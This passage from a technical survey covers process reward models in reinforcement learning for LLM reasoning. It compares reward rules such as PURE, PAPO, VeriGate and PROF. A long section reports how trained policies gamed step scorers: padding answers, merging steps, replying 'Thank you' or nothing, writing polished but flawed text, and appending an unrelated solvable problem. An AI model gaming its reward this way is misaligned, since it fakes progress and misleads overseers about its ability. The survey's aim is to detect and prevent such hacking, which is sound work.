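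The scale of the scores affects which steps training discourages. In the training example that Cheng and colleagues print, their PRM gives wrong steps negative scores. The algebra scores from the first section, rescaled so that 0.5 becomes 0, are 0.96, 0.90, −0.40 and 0.80. After the transformation, the first three steps each have a return of about −0.40, and the last has a return of about 0. Training therefore discourages the false step and the two steps before it, but has little effect on the last step, the correct subtraction. On the original scale from 0 to 1, the returns would be about 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0. The subtraction would have the lowest return, so training would discourage it more than the false step.

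The printed example has nine steps. The first three plan the solution, and the other six carry it out, with mistakes. Under summation, the planning steps have returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps have negative returns. Training on these returns would teach the policy to plan without ever solving the problem. Under the minimum rule, all nine returns are negative, and the lowest, −0.32, falls on the first wrong step.

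PURE uses a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K, which suits taking the minimum of the step scores. If the PRM estimated future success instead, early steps would often receive the lowest score because the problem is hard, even when the steps are correct.

### Rewarding progress towards the answer

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that step rewards are meant to help the policy find right answers, and that it may need to take trivial or even incorrect steps on the way. They therefore reward progress, the change a step makes to the probability of success.

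The change in the chance of success is more informative about a step than the level, because the level also reflects the quality of the earlier steps. In one of their examples, a step from a promising position lowers the chance of success by 0.05, and a step from a poorer position raises it by 0.20. The chance is still higher after the first step, so rewarding the level would favor the harmful step.

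Setlur and colleagues call the model whose chance of success is measured the prover, and argue that it should not be the policy being trained. Policy-gradient algorithms already credit each step with its advantage under the policy, so adding that advantage again makes the update larger without changing its direction.

A prover that is too weak fails from everywhere, and one that is too strong succeeds from everywhere, so neither registers much progress. One way to build a prover of adjustable strength is to let the policy make K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. If the policy alone succeeds with probability q, this best-of-K prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. Suppose a good step raises the policy's own chance from 10% to 20%:

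| Attempts by the prover | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the policy itself) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.97 | over 0.99 | 0.03 |

Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much an idealized update improves the policy. The bound is higher when the prover's progress values vary more across the steps the policy might take, and lower when the steps that are good for the prover differ greatly from those that are good for the policy. It does not require the prover to solve problems better than the policy. In their reinforcement learning runs, a 2B model was the best prover for both a 2B and a 9B policy, although both policies soon outperformed it.

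Writing p for the prover's chance of success after step h, the combined objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\text{final answer is right}] + \alpha \sum_{h} \mathbb{E}\left[p_h - p_{h-1}\right]$$

and α sets the weight of progress. In the update, each step is credited with the policy's own chance of success after it plus α times the prover's progress. With α = 1 and the four-attempt prover, the good step in the table earns 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45. A bad step that cuts the policy's chance from 10% to 5% earns 0.05 − 0.16 = −0.11. The gap between the two steps grows from 0.15 to 0.56.

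Rewarding progress resembles potential-based shaping, since progress is a difference between neighbouring scores, but each step gets credit only for its own progress. If a step's return also included all later progress, the sum would telescope to the final result minus the prover's chance of success before the step, and the prover would not affect which policy is best.

If the example scores are the prover's chances of solving the problem, starting at 0.5, the short answer's first step earns 0.4 and the padded answer's first step earns 0.1. Every other step earns nothing. Three of those steps are sound, but they don't raise the prover's chance, which was already 90%. For the same reason, the false step in the algebra solution would lose little or nothing. Progress rewards credit steps that help reach the answer, which is a different aim from making the reasoning valid.

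### Step scores inside GRPO

GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so step scores need a comparison too. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, pools every step score from every answer to the question. It subtracts the pooled mean, divides by the pooled standard deviation, and gives each token the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onwards:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \sum_{k\,\ge\,\text{step of } t} \frac{r_{i,k}-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

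For a group of just the two example answers, the mean of the 16 scores is 0.675 and the standard deviation is 0.13. Normalizing changes the score of each sound step to +1.73 and that of each padded step to −0.58. The first step has an advantage of +6.9 in the short answer and −6.9 in the padded one. The policy is now penalized for padding, because each padded step scores below average.

This protection works only if the padding scores below average. If the PRM gives the twelve trivial steps 0.95, slightly above the 0.9 of the sound ones, the two advantages swap, to +6.9 for the padded answer and −6.9 for the short one. Because of the division by the standard deviation, a gap of 0.05, which may be noise, produces as strong a preference as the earlier gap of 0.3.

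Cheng and colleagues found that a step-level baseline, which subtracts the other answers' average step reward from each step, can favor answers with fewer steps. The total of PURE's transformed scores doesn't grow with the number of steps, but the total subtracted does, because the baseline applies to every step. Suppose every step scores 0.9 in both the twelve-step answer and the four-step one. The transformed rewards are 0.075 per step for the long answer and 0.225 for the short one, and both total 0.9. After subtracting the other answer's average, the short answer earns 4 × 0.15 = 0.6 and the long one 12 × (−0.15) = −1.8. A policy trained this way ended up writing each answer as one very long step. PURE avoids this by subtracting a single baseline from each token's return and computing that baseline without using the number of steps.

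Developers can also keep the usual GRPO advantage for the outcome and add a separate term for the process. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), which studies models that operate graphical interfaces, standardizes the process rewards over all steps in the group and adds the result to the outcome advantage. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) adds a form of progress reward that needs no PRM. For each segment of reasoning, this reward is 1.2 times the increase in the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

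Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, show why the order of combining and normalizing rewards matters. They had a language model grade each solution's reasoning as 0, 0.5 or 1, and first tried multiplying this grade by the outcome reward before normalizing. In a group of eight, suppose two answers are right with a grade of 1, two are right with a grade of 0.5, and four are wrong. Their multiplied rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, which normalize to advantages of 1.51, 0.30 and −0.90. Most of the spread comes from the difference between right and wrong answers, and this compresses the difference between the reasoning grades.

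PAPO computes two advantages and adds them:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i^{\text{out}}-\mu^{\text{out}}}{\sigma^{\text{out}}} + \frac{r_i^{\text{proc}}-\mu_C^{\text{proc}}}{\sigma_C^{\text{proc}}}$$

The first term compares all answers on correctness. The second compares only the right answers, the set C, on their reasoning, and is 0 for wrong answers or when fewer than two are right. In the example, the well-reasoned right answers get 1 + 1 = 2, and the wrong ones get −1. The right answers with flawed reasoning get 1 − 1 = 0, so training no longer reinforces them. If only one of the four right answers were flawed, its advantage would be −0.73, and training would discourage it almost as strongly as a wrong answer.

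Separate normalization also appears outside work on reasoning. *MemCalib* (2026), a study of how agents use memory, describes a method called GDPO that normalizes each kind of reward before adding them. PAPO's own contribution is to compare process scores only among correct answers, so a wrong answer gets no credit for looking thorough.

The second term also provides a training signal when every answer in a group is right, a case in which outcome-only GRPO gives every answer zero advantage. In a run with a 7B model, Tan and colleagues saw the share of answers with zero advantage rise from about 40% to 69% as the policy improved. However, the multiplied reward gives the same advantages as PAPO when every answer is right, so any benefit over multiplication must come from groups with both right and wrong answers. PAPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it separates good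 solutions from bad ones without locating the bad step.

### Letting the outcome check decide when steps count

PAPO is already a partial gate, because it counts process grades only for right answers. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) does nearly the reverse, using step scores only when every answer in a group is wrong. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, it ignores the PRM and applies ordinary GRPO. If every answer is right, it leaves the group alone.

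In that case, VeriGate adds up the scores from each step to the end of the answer and then normalizes these sums over the group:

$$c_{i,j}=\sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j}=\frac{c_{i,j}-\bar{c}}{\sigma(c)}$$

Sᵢ is the number of steps in answer i. The formula resembles the one in *DeepSeekMath*, but it sums before normalizing, which brings back the original flaw. If the two example answers are both wrong, the sums run from 3.6 down to 0.9 for the short answer and from 7.2 down to 0.6 for the padded one, with a mean of 3.49 and a standard deviation of 2.00. The padded answer's first step gets +1.86 and the short answer's first step gets +0.06. Training would discourage three of the four sound steps and encourage seven of the padded ones.

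Agrawal and colleagues prove that their advantages don't change if a trick raises or rescales all the sums for a question by the same amount. The proof doesn't cover padding, which raises one answer's sums more than another's. VeriGate's main protection is its gate, but the gate opens often. An untrained 7B policy got every sampled answer wrong on 41.7% of MATH problems and on 79.2% of those in DAPO-MATH, a harder training set.

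*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) uses step scores in every group but treats right and wrong answers differently. Its method, PROGRS, combines the step scores into one process score per answer, roughly an average with a penalty for abrupt changes. A right answer keeps its process score as a bonus, while a wrong answer gets its score minus the average score of the wrong answers in its group. PROGRS then weights the result and adds it to the usual outcome advantage.

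In one case, a model had to find the maximum of (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. It assumed that all four variables are equal and got 3/4, but the true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The argument was tidy, and the PRM gave it 0.736. The average wrong answer in the group scored 0.643, so its bonus was only 0.093, the difference between the two scores. The wrong answers' bonuses always add up to zero, so one wrong answer can gain only if others lose. If the two example answers are both wrong, the short one gets +0.15 and the padded one −0.15 before weighting, because the calculation doesn't depend on length.

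PROF, by Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, keeps step scores out of the reward altogether and uses them to choose the training samples:

1. The policy writes more answers than the update needs.
2. An outcome check divides them into right and wrong, and a PRM gives each answer its average step score.
3. Among the right answers, PROF keeps those with the highest averages. It discards right answers with only one step or with too many.
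4. Among the wrong answers, it keeps either a random selection or those with the lowest averages, depending on the version.
5. Ordinary GRPO trains on the kept answers, balanced as evenly as possible between right and wrong, with the outcome as the only reward.

If both example answers are right and only one can be kept, PROF keeps the short one. If both are wrong, the version that ranks wrong answers keeps the padded one, so that training does not penalize a mostly sound attempt for its final answer. A higher PRM score can improve an answer's chance of selection but cannot raise its reward.

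PROF filters out most but not all correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning. Ye and colleagues had Claude check 2,000 samples from a 7B model, and it found flawed reasoning in 26.3% of the correct answers. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct answers removed 65.9% of those with flawed reasoning, compared with about 50% if half had been discarded at random. This would leave flawed reasoning in about 18% of the answers PROF kept.

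### When every sampled answer is wrong

A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing all eight attempts. Outcome-only GRPO then gives every attempt the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from the rewards. If the training objective includes the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, only that penalty still updates the policy, and Agrawal and colleagues warn that this can make the policy unlearn what it has gained on hard problems.

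| Method | Role of the process scores | What remains when all answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with an outcome check | none | nothing |
| *DeepSeekMath*'s process version | replace the outcome reward | a separate advantage for each step |
| PURE | minimum rule, with or without an outcome reward | a separate return for each step |
| Progress rewards | added at every step | credit for steps that helped the prover |
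| PAPO | compare right answers | nothing |
| VeriGate | used only in this case | a separate advantage for each step |
| PROGRS | added for each answer, centred among wrong ones | a ranking of whole answers |
| PROF | select samples | nothing |

PROF makes it less likely that every attempt fails, because it samples more answers than it keeps. With sixteen attempts instead of eight, the chance drops from 0.66 to 0.44.

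When the outcome check can't separate the answers, the quality of any remaining training signal depends entirely on the scorer. Scorers also do worst on these problems. Agrawal and colleagues compared the PRM's scores with the correctness of final answers and found reasonable agreement on MATH problems, much less on olympiad problems, and the least on DAPO-MATH, where many right solutions scored low. A gate that uses the PRM only on the hardest problems prevents its scores from overriding a reliable outcome check, but relies on them where they are least accurate.

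## How do policies exploit step scorers, and what stops them?

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring text more likely, whatever the reason for the score. If a scorer overrates some kind of text and the policy happens to write it, training makes the policy write more of it. Benchmarks such as ProcessBench rarely expose these weaknesses, because their solutions come from models that were not trained against the scorer.

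Policies can exploit flaws in the scorer, which may overrate bad text, or in the reward rule, which may reward text too heavily even when the scorer has judged it correctly. A better scorer can't fix a bad rule, so the remedy depends on which of the two has failed. Most published cases come from models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters training on mathematics problems.

### Padding the answer

Gao and colleagues found the simplest form of padding, in which policies earn high rewards by repeating correct but unnecessary steps. The PRM scored these steps correctly, but the reward was the sum of the step scores, so each extra step increased it. The team proposed capping the scores and rewarding differences between neighbouring steps' scores, which removes most of the gain from an extra step.

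The same thing happens in programming. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, trained models of about 7 billion parameters with a PRM that scores every line of code. The PRM learned from hard Monte Carlo labels, which are +1 if at least one of 20 completions passes all the unit tests and −1 if none does. A policy can get more reward from such a PRM by spreading a program over more lines or by adding comments. Comments are especially safe because they don't affect how a program runs, so a comment after sound code nearly always deserves the label +1.

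In this study, a program that passes all its tests earns 1 plus 0.025 times its PRM reward, and one that fails earns 0.25 times its PRM reward. If the PRM reward were simply the sum of the line scores, padding could make a failing program earn more than a passing one. A failing program with 20 lines that score 0.6 each would earn 3.0, while a passing program with 10 lines that score 0.9 each would earn about 1.2.

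Dai and colleagues normalize the PRM reward by length. If this reward is the average line score, the failing program gets 0.15 and the passing one 1.02. As long as line scores stay between −1 and 1, any failing program then gets at most 0.25 and any passing one at least 0.975. They also label comments as neutral, so a comment adds no reward by itself.

Averaging step scores still rewards padding when the extra steps score higher than the rest. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B policy against a 14B generative verifier that labels each step and gives a verdict on the whole solution. In one version, the verdict counted for 60% of the reward and the share of steps marked correct for 40%. Solutions kept getting longer as training went on.

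One of the problems asks for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The policy solved it in 19 steps at training step 80 but used 39 at training step 270. The longer solution begins with a statement that one must understand the problem and its notation, followed by separate steps explaining that 17 and 97 are each written in base b. Both solutions reach the correct answer, 70.

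The gain from this is small but reliable. If the verifier wrongly marks two steps as incorrect in each version, the share of correct steps rises from 17/19 to 37/39, which adds about 0.02 to the reward. When all the answers in a group get the same verdict, their rewards differ only in this share, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns even small differences into large advantages.

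Rahman and colleagues also tried a more selective rule, which credited only the steps marked correct in answers with above-average rewards and penalized only the steps marked wrong in answers with below-average rewards. Step counts grew even faster under this rule. The verifier had trouble with long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong, so a long failed answer received little penalty. To counter this, the team added a penalty related to the number of steps, but the paper does not define it.

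In another version, the reward depended only on the verifier's score for the whole solution, and the policy learned to append a different problem that it could solve. One problem was to find how many minutes a woman's 9-kilometre walk, including a coffee stop, would take at a new speed. The policy answered 2.5, which is one of her walking speeds, instead of 204. It then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, which was not part of the problem, and the verifier gave the whole text a reward of 1.

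With this trick, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. An outcome reward model trained on the same data also failed, at around step 400, so the weakness is not specific to checking steps. Format rules fixed the problem by giving no reward to an answer unless it had exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with no text after the answer. Under these rules, training on the verdict was stable and accuracy improved.

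### Putting everything into one step

Some reward rules instead make policies merge their steps. One rule that Rahman and colleagues tested gives each correct step a reward of 1/K, where K is the number of steps in the answer, so a fully correct answer gets a total of 1 however many steps it has. But the rule then subtracts the average reward over all the steps in the group from each step's reward, so answers with more steps lose more in total.

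Suppose a group has two fully correct answers, one written as a single step and the other as ten. The single step has a reward of 1 and each of the ten has 0.1. The eleven rewards have a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.26, so the single step normalizes to +3.2 and each of the ten to −0.32. The first step of the longer answer gets the sum of all ten, −3.2. The answers are equally good, but training strongly favors the single-step one. The policy did learn to put its whole solution between one pair of step markers.

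Cheng and colleagues found the same flaw when they tried a step-level baseline in PURE. Their PRM splits text at blank lines, and the policy stopped writing blank lines. In one example, a triangle has sides PQ = QR = 34 and PR = 32, and the problem asks for the length of the median from Q. The policy placed the triangle on a coordinate grid with a right angle at Q and put R 32 from Q instead of 34. It then correctly calculated the median of that triangle as √545, or about 23.3, but the true length is 30.

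A PRM that scored this solution line by line could have given a low score to the line that misplaced the triangle. Because the solution has only one step, the PRM can give it only one score and in effect becomes an outcome reward model. The reward rule alone causes this problem, and changing the baseline, as PURE does, is enough to fix it.

### Saying as little as possible

A policy can also avoid mistakes by not attempting the problem. The mildest form is to plan a solution without carrying it out. Asked to compute 1/cos² 10° + 1/sin² 20° + 1/sin² 40°, which equals 12, one of Cheng and colleagues' policies wrote seven steps with headings but never calculated anything. The steps included rewriting the terms with identities, looking for relationships between the angles and, finally, adding the results "to arrive at the final numerical value".

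Adding up step scores to compute the reward favors planning over calculation. A run with this rule collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the policy averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. Checking final answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. Training remained stable for more than 200 steps when the reward was the lowest step score instead of the sum.

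At step 270, however, it failed in another way. The policy began to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, and the PRM scored these replies highly. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that used only PRM rewards. They blame the design of the PRM, which scores each step from the text before it and can't tell that nothing will follow. A reply like "Thank you" contains no mathematical error, and a good solution could still come after it.

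A PRM's training labels affect how soon this happens and what form it takes. Gadetsky and colleagues compared two 14B PRMs with the same architecture, trained on the same PRM800K solutions, one using the human labels and the other using their unsupervised method. They then trained three policies against each PRM for up to 532 iterations, using PURE's minimum rule.

| Policy | PRM with human labels | Unsupervised PRM |
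|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | collapsed within 50 iterations | no collapse |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | collapsed after several hundred iterations | no collapse |
| Qwen2.5-7B | collapsed near iteration 30 | collapsed near iteration 100 |

With the human-labelled PRM, the collapsed policies wrote empty or extremely short replies, which received a reward of about 0.65. One policy later switched to continuing the instructions in the prompt, with remarks about when to box an answer. With the unsupervised PRM, the one policy that collapsed wrote a single sensible opening step and then stopped. For the equation |2n − 7| = 3, it explained that there are two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, without solving either. Such replies scored between 0.94 and 0.99.

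To find out why the two PRMs differed, the team trained a third one by the ordinary supervised method, but on labels from the unsupervised PRM. The policy still exploited it, this time by writing a full solution as one long step. The empty replies did not return, so they seem to come from the human labels and not from the supervised training method. It is still unknown why those labels would encourage empty replies.

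Even a PRM that does well on benchmarks can reward an empty answer. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5B policy with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American math competition, using only PRM scores as the reward. One of their scorers was the Qwen team's 7B PRM, which had beaten GPT-4o on ProcessBench. The reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps, and accuracy fell to 0%. For every problem, the policy wrote "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

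That PRM looked for the first error, as it was trained to do, and the sentence contains none. A PRM that estimates the chance of future success should resist this trick on hard problems, because an opening remark doesn't change that chance, which is close to zero for a small model on competition problems.

A simple format rule would also help. Cheng and colleagues gave no reward for format, so a reply wasn't penalized for lacking an answer. A rule like the one in *ScalePRM*, which requires a boxed result, would give 0 to greetings, empty replies and lone opening sentences. The policy might then learn to write one harmless sentence followed by a guess, but the PRM would at least have an answer to score.

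### Style without substance

With the other PRM that Tiwari and colleagues used, a 1.5B model from Skywork that estimates the chance of success, the same policy kept writing full solutions. Its reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while its accuracy on the training problems peaked at 3 to 4%. Low accuracy is expected because AIME problems are very hard for a policy of this size, but the PRM should have estimated a chance of success near 0 for solutions that almost always end in a wrong answer.

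The team wanted to know how much of the increase came from the wording. They took the trained policy's solutions to problems from the following year's competition and reworded them without changing the mathematics. If the PRM had been responding to the reasoning, the scores should have stayed about the same. The untrained policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average, the trained policy's scored 0.641, and the reworded ones scored 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

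$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}=\frac{0.169}{0.395}\approx 43\%$$

Rewording alone probably doesn't explain a drop of this size. When the team reworded ordinary ProcessBench solutions, the scores from Skywork's larger 7B PRM fell by only 0.02 on average. The policy had apparently found phrases that raised the PRM's scores, and rewording removed some of them.

The other 57% of the gain survived the rewording, but it isn't necessarily an improvement in reasoning. Tiwari and colleagues describe the trained policy's work as elaborate but flawed. A solution can look more thorough in ways that rewording preserves, for example by introducing more variables or considering more cases, and still be wrong. The 43% is therefore better read as a low estimate of the spurious share of the gain.

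Policies can exploit LLM judges in the same way. Before developing PAPO, which compares process grades only among right answers, Tan and colleagues trained a 7B policy on process grades alone. A 20B language model graded the reasoning in each solution using a rubric and a reference solution. It graded each solution as a whole, so it was not strictly a step scorer.

Over the first 300 steps of the run, accuracy on olympiad problems rose to 44.0%. Then the answers became much longer, because wordy solutions earned better grades, and accuracy stopped improving. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the average grade rose to the maximum. By then the policy was answering with memorized, high-scoring filler unrelated to the question.

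Tan and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop drove the collapse. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong, and the judge gives seven of them 0 but gives the eighth, a long one, 0.5. The mean is 0.06 and the standard deviation 0.17, so GRPO gives the long answer an advantage of about 2.6, the same as a single perfect answer among seven failures would receive. The policy then writes more long answers, the judge overscores more of them, and the cycle repeats.

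The judge was reasonably good by the usual standard. On 500 ordinary solutions to MATH problems, its grades matched the majority verdict of three human annotators 91.2% of the time. But a policy in training increasingly produces solutions like the other 8.8%, where the judge disagreed with that majority, rather than a random sample of ordinary ones.

PAPO stopped the collapse by counting the grades only among right answers. Its answers still grew to about 4,600 tokens, but accuracy rose too, reaching about 52% near the end of training. Some of the added length was useful. On problems solved by both PAPO and a policy trained only on final answers, 47.7% of PAPO's solutions included an explicit check of the result, compared with 22.7% of the other policy's.

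In a further test of this restriction, the team replaced the judge's grade with the length of the answer, an obviously bad measure of reasoning. When the length reward applied to all answers, accuracy collapsed to 1.7%. When it applied only to right answers, accuracy peaked at 47.0% and then slipped to 40.5%. So a bad scorer still does some harm with the restriction in place, but far less.

### Drifting away from the verifier's training data

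A PRM learns from solutions that particular models wrote before the policy's training began. As the policy changes, its answers become less like those solutions, and the PRM's scores become less reliable. For example, PRM800K presumably contains few birthday greetings, so a PRM trained on it has had little or no training in how to score one.

*AgentPRM* (2025), a study of agents (language models that act over many turns), shows the effect of having too little of this data. In one run, with a PRM trained on 10,000 rollouts (recorded attempts at the task), the process reward kept rising while the agents' success rate fell. A PRM trained on 70,000 rollouts was harder to exploit.

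The source of the data matters as well as the amount. Dai and colleagues first ran reinforcement learning with unit tests alone, saved the policy at four evenly spaced points, and trained the PRM on programs collected from all four versions. This prepares the PRM for the way code changes as a policy improves, but not for tricks such as comment padding, which become worthwhile only once the PRM is part of the reward.

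To cover those tricks, a PRM's training data must include outputs from a policy that has trained against the PRM. Cheng and colleagues recommend alternating between training the policy and training the PRM, so that each round's exploits become negative examples for the next version of the PRM, but they did not try it. PRIME, another method from 2025, updates its reward model continually during training. Such updates need reliable labels, since a PRM trained on its own mistaken scores would only reinforce its errors.

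### Which remedies hold up?

Format rules are the easiest remedy to apply because they need no reference answers or new training data, and a few lines of code can enforce them. In *ScalePRM*, the policy improved with format rules but had near-zero accuracy without them. However, these rules only block exploits that someone has already noticed and can describe precisely. No format rule could detect the elaborate but flawed solutions that the Skywork PRM rewarded.

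More and fresher verifier data can help with those, because it changes what the scorer recognizes, but it does not fix faults in the reward rule. It is also the most expensive remedy, and the published evidence suggests that it only delays exploitation.

Unlike the other remedies, an outcome check rewards the policy for solving the problem. Cheng and colleagues had reference answers for only 800 of their 8,000 problems, but adding a reward for correct answers on those was enough to keep PURE stable in their main experiments, and they present this as a practical solution.

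Gadetsky and colleagues had less success with the same mixture and code. All three policies trained against the human-labelled PRM still collapsed, and in one run the policy collapsed earlier with the outcome check than without it.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. The policy can't tell which problems have a reference answer. If it solves 70% of all problems, and a right answer earns an extra 1 on a tenth of them, the outcome check adds only 0.07 to its average reward. An empty reply earned about 0.65 from the human-labelled PRM, so honest solutions would need an average PRM reward of more than 0.58 to score higher. Under the minimum rule, a single doubtful step can pull a solution below that. If every problem were checked, the outcome reward would add 0.7, and honest solutions would easily score higher than empty replies. Whether a small share of checked problems is enough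 therefore depends on how the PRM scores empty replies.

Even with an outcome check, training can collapse if the process rewards are weighted too heavily. When Cheng and colleagues doubled their weight in a run that mixed both rewards, training of a 7B policy collapsed at step 365. It collapsed because the policy had begun to write long, highly repetitive solutions, not because of empty replies or merged steps. The solutions still contained the right answer, so they passed the outcome check.

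Wrong answers had been long and repetitive for some time, but this did no harm because training discouraged them. At step 361, repetition first appeared in answers marked correct, and training began to reinforce it. Four steps later, rewards and accuracy dropped sharply. The team tried using a program to find repeated strings of text and treating the answers that contained them as wrong. The policy then repeated itself in near-synonyms, which the program could not detect, and training still collapsed.

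The PRM could in principle have caught the repetition, but its training data contained no similar examples. The outcome check could not catch it because it scores only the final answer. Mixing two rewards protects against an exploit only if at least one of them penalizes it.

The strongest protection in these studies is to apply an outcome check to every problem and count process scores only among correct answers, as PAPO does. A wrong answer then can't gain reward through its style. However, the process scores provide no training signal on problems the policy never solves, where step-level feedback would be most useful. The method also needs a reference answer for every problem, and much of the appeal of PRMs is that they can work without one.

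Agreement among the policy's own answers cannot safely replace a reference answer. Rahman and colleagues rewarded each solution for matching the most common answer among 16 samples. This worked about as well as using reference answers for 150 training steps. Then the policy learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned the maximum reward.

### What to watch during training

All these collapses left traces in quantities that are easy to record, and some of the traces appeared well before accuracy fell.

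| What to log | Warning sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per answer | steady growth, or a fall towards one | Rahman and colleagues: from 19 to 39 steps on the same problem |
| Answer length | a surge, or a sudden drop | Tan and colleagues: growth from step 300, crash after step 600 |
| Process reward and accuracy | reward rises while accuracy stalls or falls | Tiwari and colleagues: reward above 0.8, accuracy at most 4% |
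| Repetition and cut-off answers among those marked correct | any rise above zero | Cheng and colleagues: first signs at step 361, collapse at step 365 |
| Distance from the starting policy | a sudden jump | Gadetsky and colleagues: near iteration 30, as empty replies took over |

The gap between process reward and accuracy is the most direct sign of reward hacking. Measuring it requires some problems with known answers, even if those answers are not used in the training reward. The gap would not have given warning of the collapse at step 365, because process reward and accuracy fell together. Only the figures for repetition and cut-off answers, recorded separately for right and wrong solutions, gave advance warning.

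Step count and length need no reference answers, but they are harder to interpret. PAPO's answers grew longer while the policy was improving, so growth alone is no reason to stop a run. Growth is more worrying when accuracy has stopped rising or the new steps only restate the problem. Reading a few of the highest-scoring answers at regular intervals is an easy way to tell the difference, and it reveals obvious failures such as "Happy Birthday" without a benchmark.

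Developers also need to save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, frequently, because they may have hundreds of training steps to react or fewer than five. Gadetsky and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 iterations, but in three of their combinations of policy and reward, all involving the human-labelled PRM, the collapse came so early that they had no usable policy to evaluate.

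## Can credit for single steps be drawn from final answers alone?

An outcome check is harder to exploit than a step scorer, but it gives one result for a whole solution, and ordinary GRPO applies that result to every token. Still, if solutions that include a certain step succeed more often than similar solutions without it, the step probably helped. Several methods use such comparisons across many solutions to credit single steps without step labels.

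### What totals reveal about steps

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) ask in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* whether a learner needs more data when it has only final results. In their setup, each of a solution's H steps receives a reward. Process data records every reward, while outcome data records only their total.

Suppose a task has two steps. The first is A or B, the second is C or D, and the situation after the first step is the same either way. A then C earns 1.0, A then D earns 0.4, B then C earns 0.8, and B then D earns 0.2. So A is worth 0.2 more than B, and C is worth 0.6 more than D. The totals don't determine how much of the 1.0 comes from A and how much from C, but the learner can find the best pair without knowing that.

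Jia and colleagues fit a reward function whose step rewards add up as closely as possible to the recorded totals. Their main theorem bounds the error of this method for any policy π:

$$\left|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\right|\;\lesssim\;H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

J(π) is the average total reward the policy earns, and the other J is the average total the fitted rewards predict. The dataset has n solutions, and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. The bound holds up to a constant factor with probability at least 1 − δ. With enough data, the predictions become accurate for every policy the data covers, so the learner can pick a good policy.

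C(π) measures that coverage:

$$C(\pi)=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\text{data}}(s,a)}$$

The numerator is how often the new policy π reaches situation s and takes step a there, and the denominator is how often the policy that produced the data does the same. If C is 2, no step is more than twice as common under π as in the data.

C compares the policies at single steps, not over complete solutions. Suppose the old policy takes the good option half the time at each of ten steps, and the new policy always takes it. If each situation is the same whatever came before, C is 2, even though a complete run of good options is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as common under the new policy. The smaller number is enough because, as the proof shows, errors in the fitted rewards can't cancel within the old solutions and add up in new ones on a large scale. When many solutions reach the same situation by different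 routes and leave it in different ways, errors before and after that point can't cancel in every combination.

Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome data is no harder to learn from than process data, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps, H. They suggest that any gap seen in practice comes from the algorithms.

This guarantee is much weaker than it sounds for language models, because a model's situation is normally the whole text so far, and different routes never lead back to the same one. In the example, C at the last step is then 1,024, and the same bound requires 512 times as much data. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss models that choose one token at a time. Process data needs the same coverage, so the comparison still holds, but the guarantee is then not useful for either kind of data.

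The theorem also bounds only the amount of data, not the computation. It assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the learner finds the best fit, which gradient descent on a large network may not do. Even the polynomial factor is large, since the bound requires 1,000 times as much data for solutions with ten times as many steps.

Another assumption is that the totals are exact. Real outcome checks sometimes reject a right answer because of its format or accept a wrong program because the tests cover too few cases. Occasional random mistakes would mostly average out, but a learner would treat systematic ones as part of the task.

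Finally, the theorem takes the dataset as given, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning has to find good solutions itself. A follow-up paper, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), gives an algorithm that can explore efficiently with outcome feedback when the task has good coverage. It also gives a two-step task where learning from outcome feedback takes a number of samples exponential in d, the dimension of the reward function. With a reward for each step, existing algorithms need only about d²/ε² samples to come within ε of the best policy. Fitting step rewards first and then exploring with them can fail completely, because the learner may get stuck where it collects no informative data.

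### Why changes in success work better than levels

Jia and colleagues have a second result for learners that can continue a solution from any step. It says that the advantages of any fixed policy μ are a valid process reward. The reason is an identity that relates the average reward of π to that of μ:

$$J(\pi)=J(\mu)+\mathbb E_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

Because J(μ) is constant, the policy that maximizes total advantage also maximizes true reward. This holds even if μ is poor, though a poor μ may slow learning.

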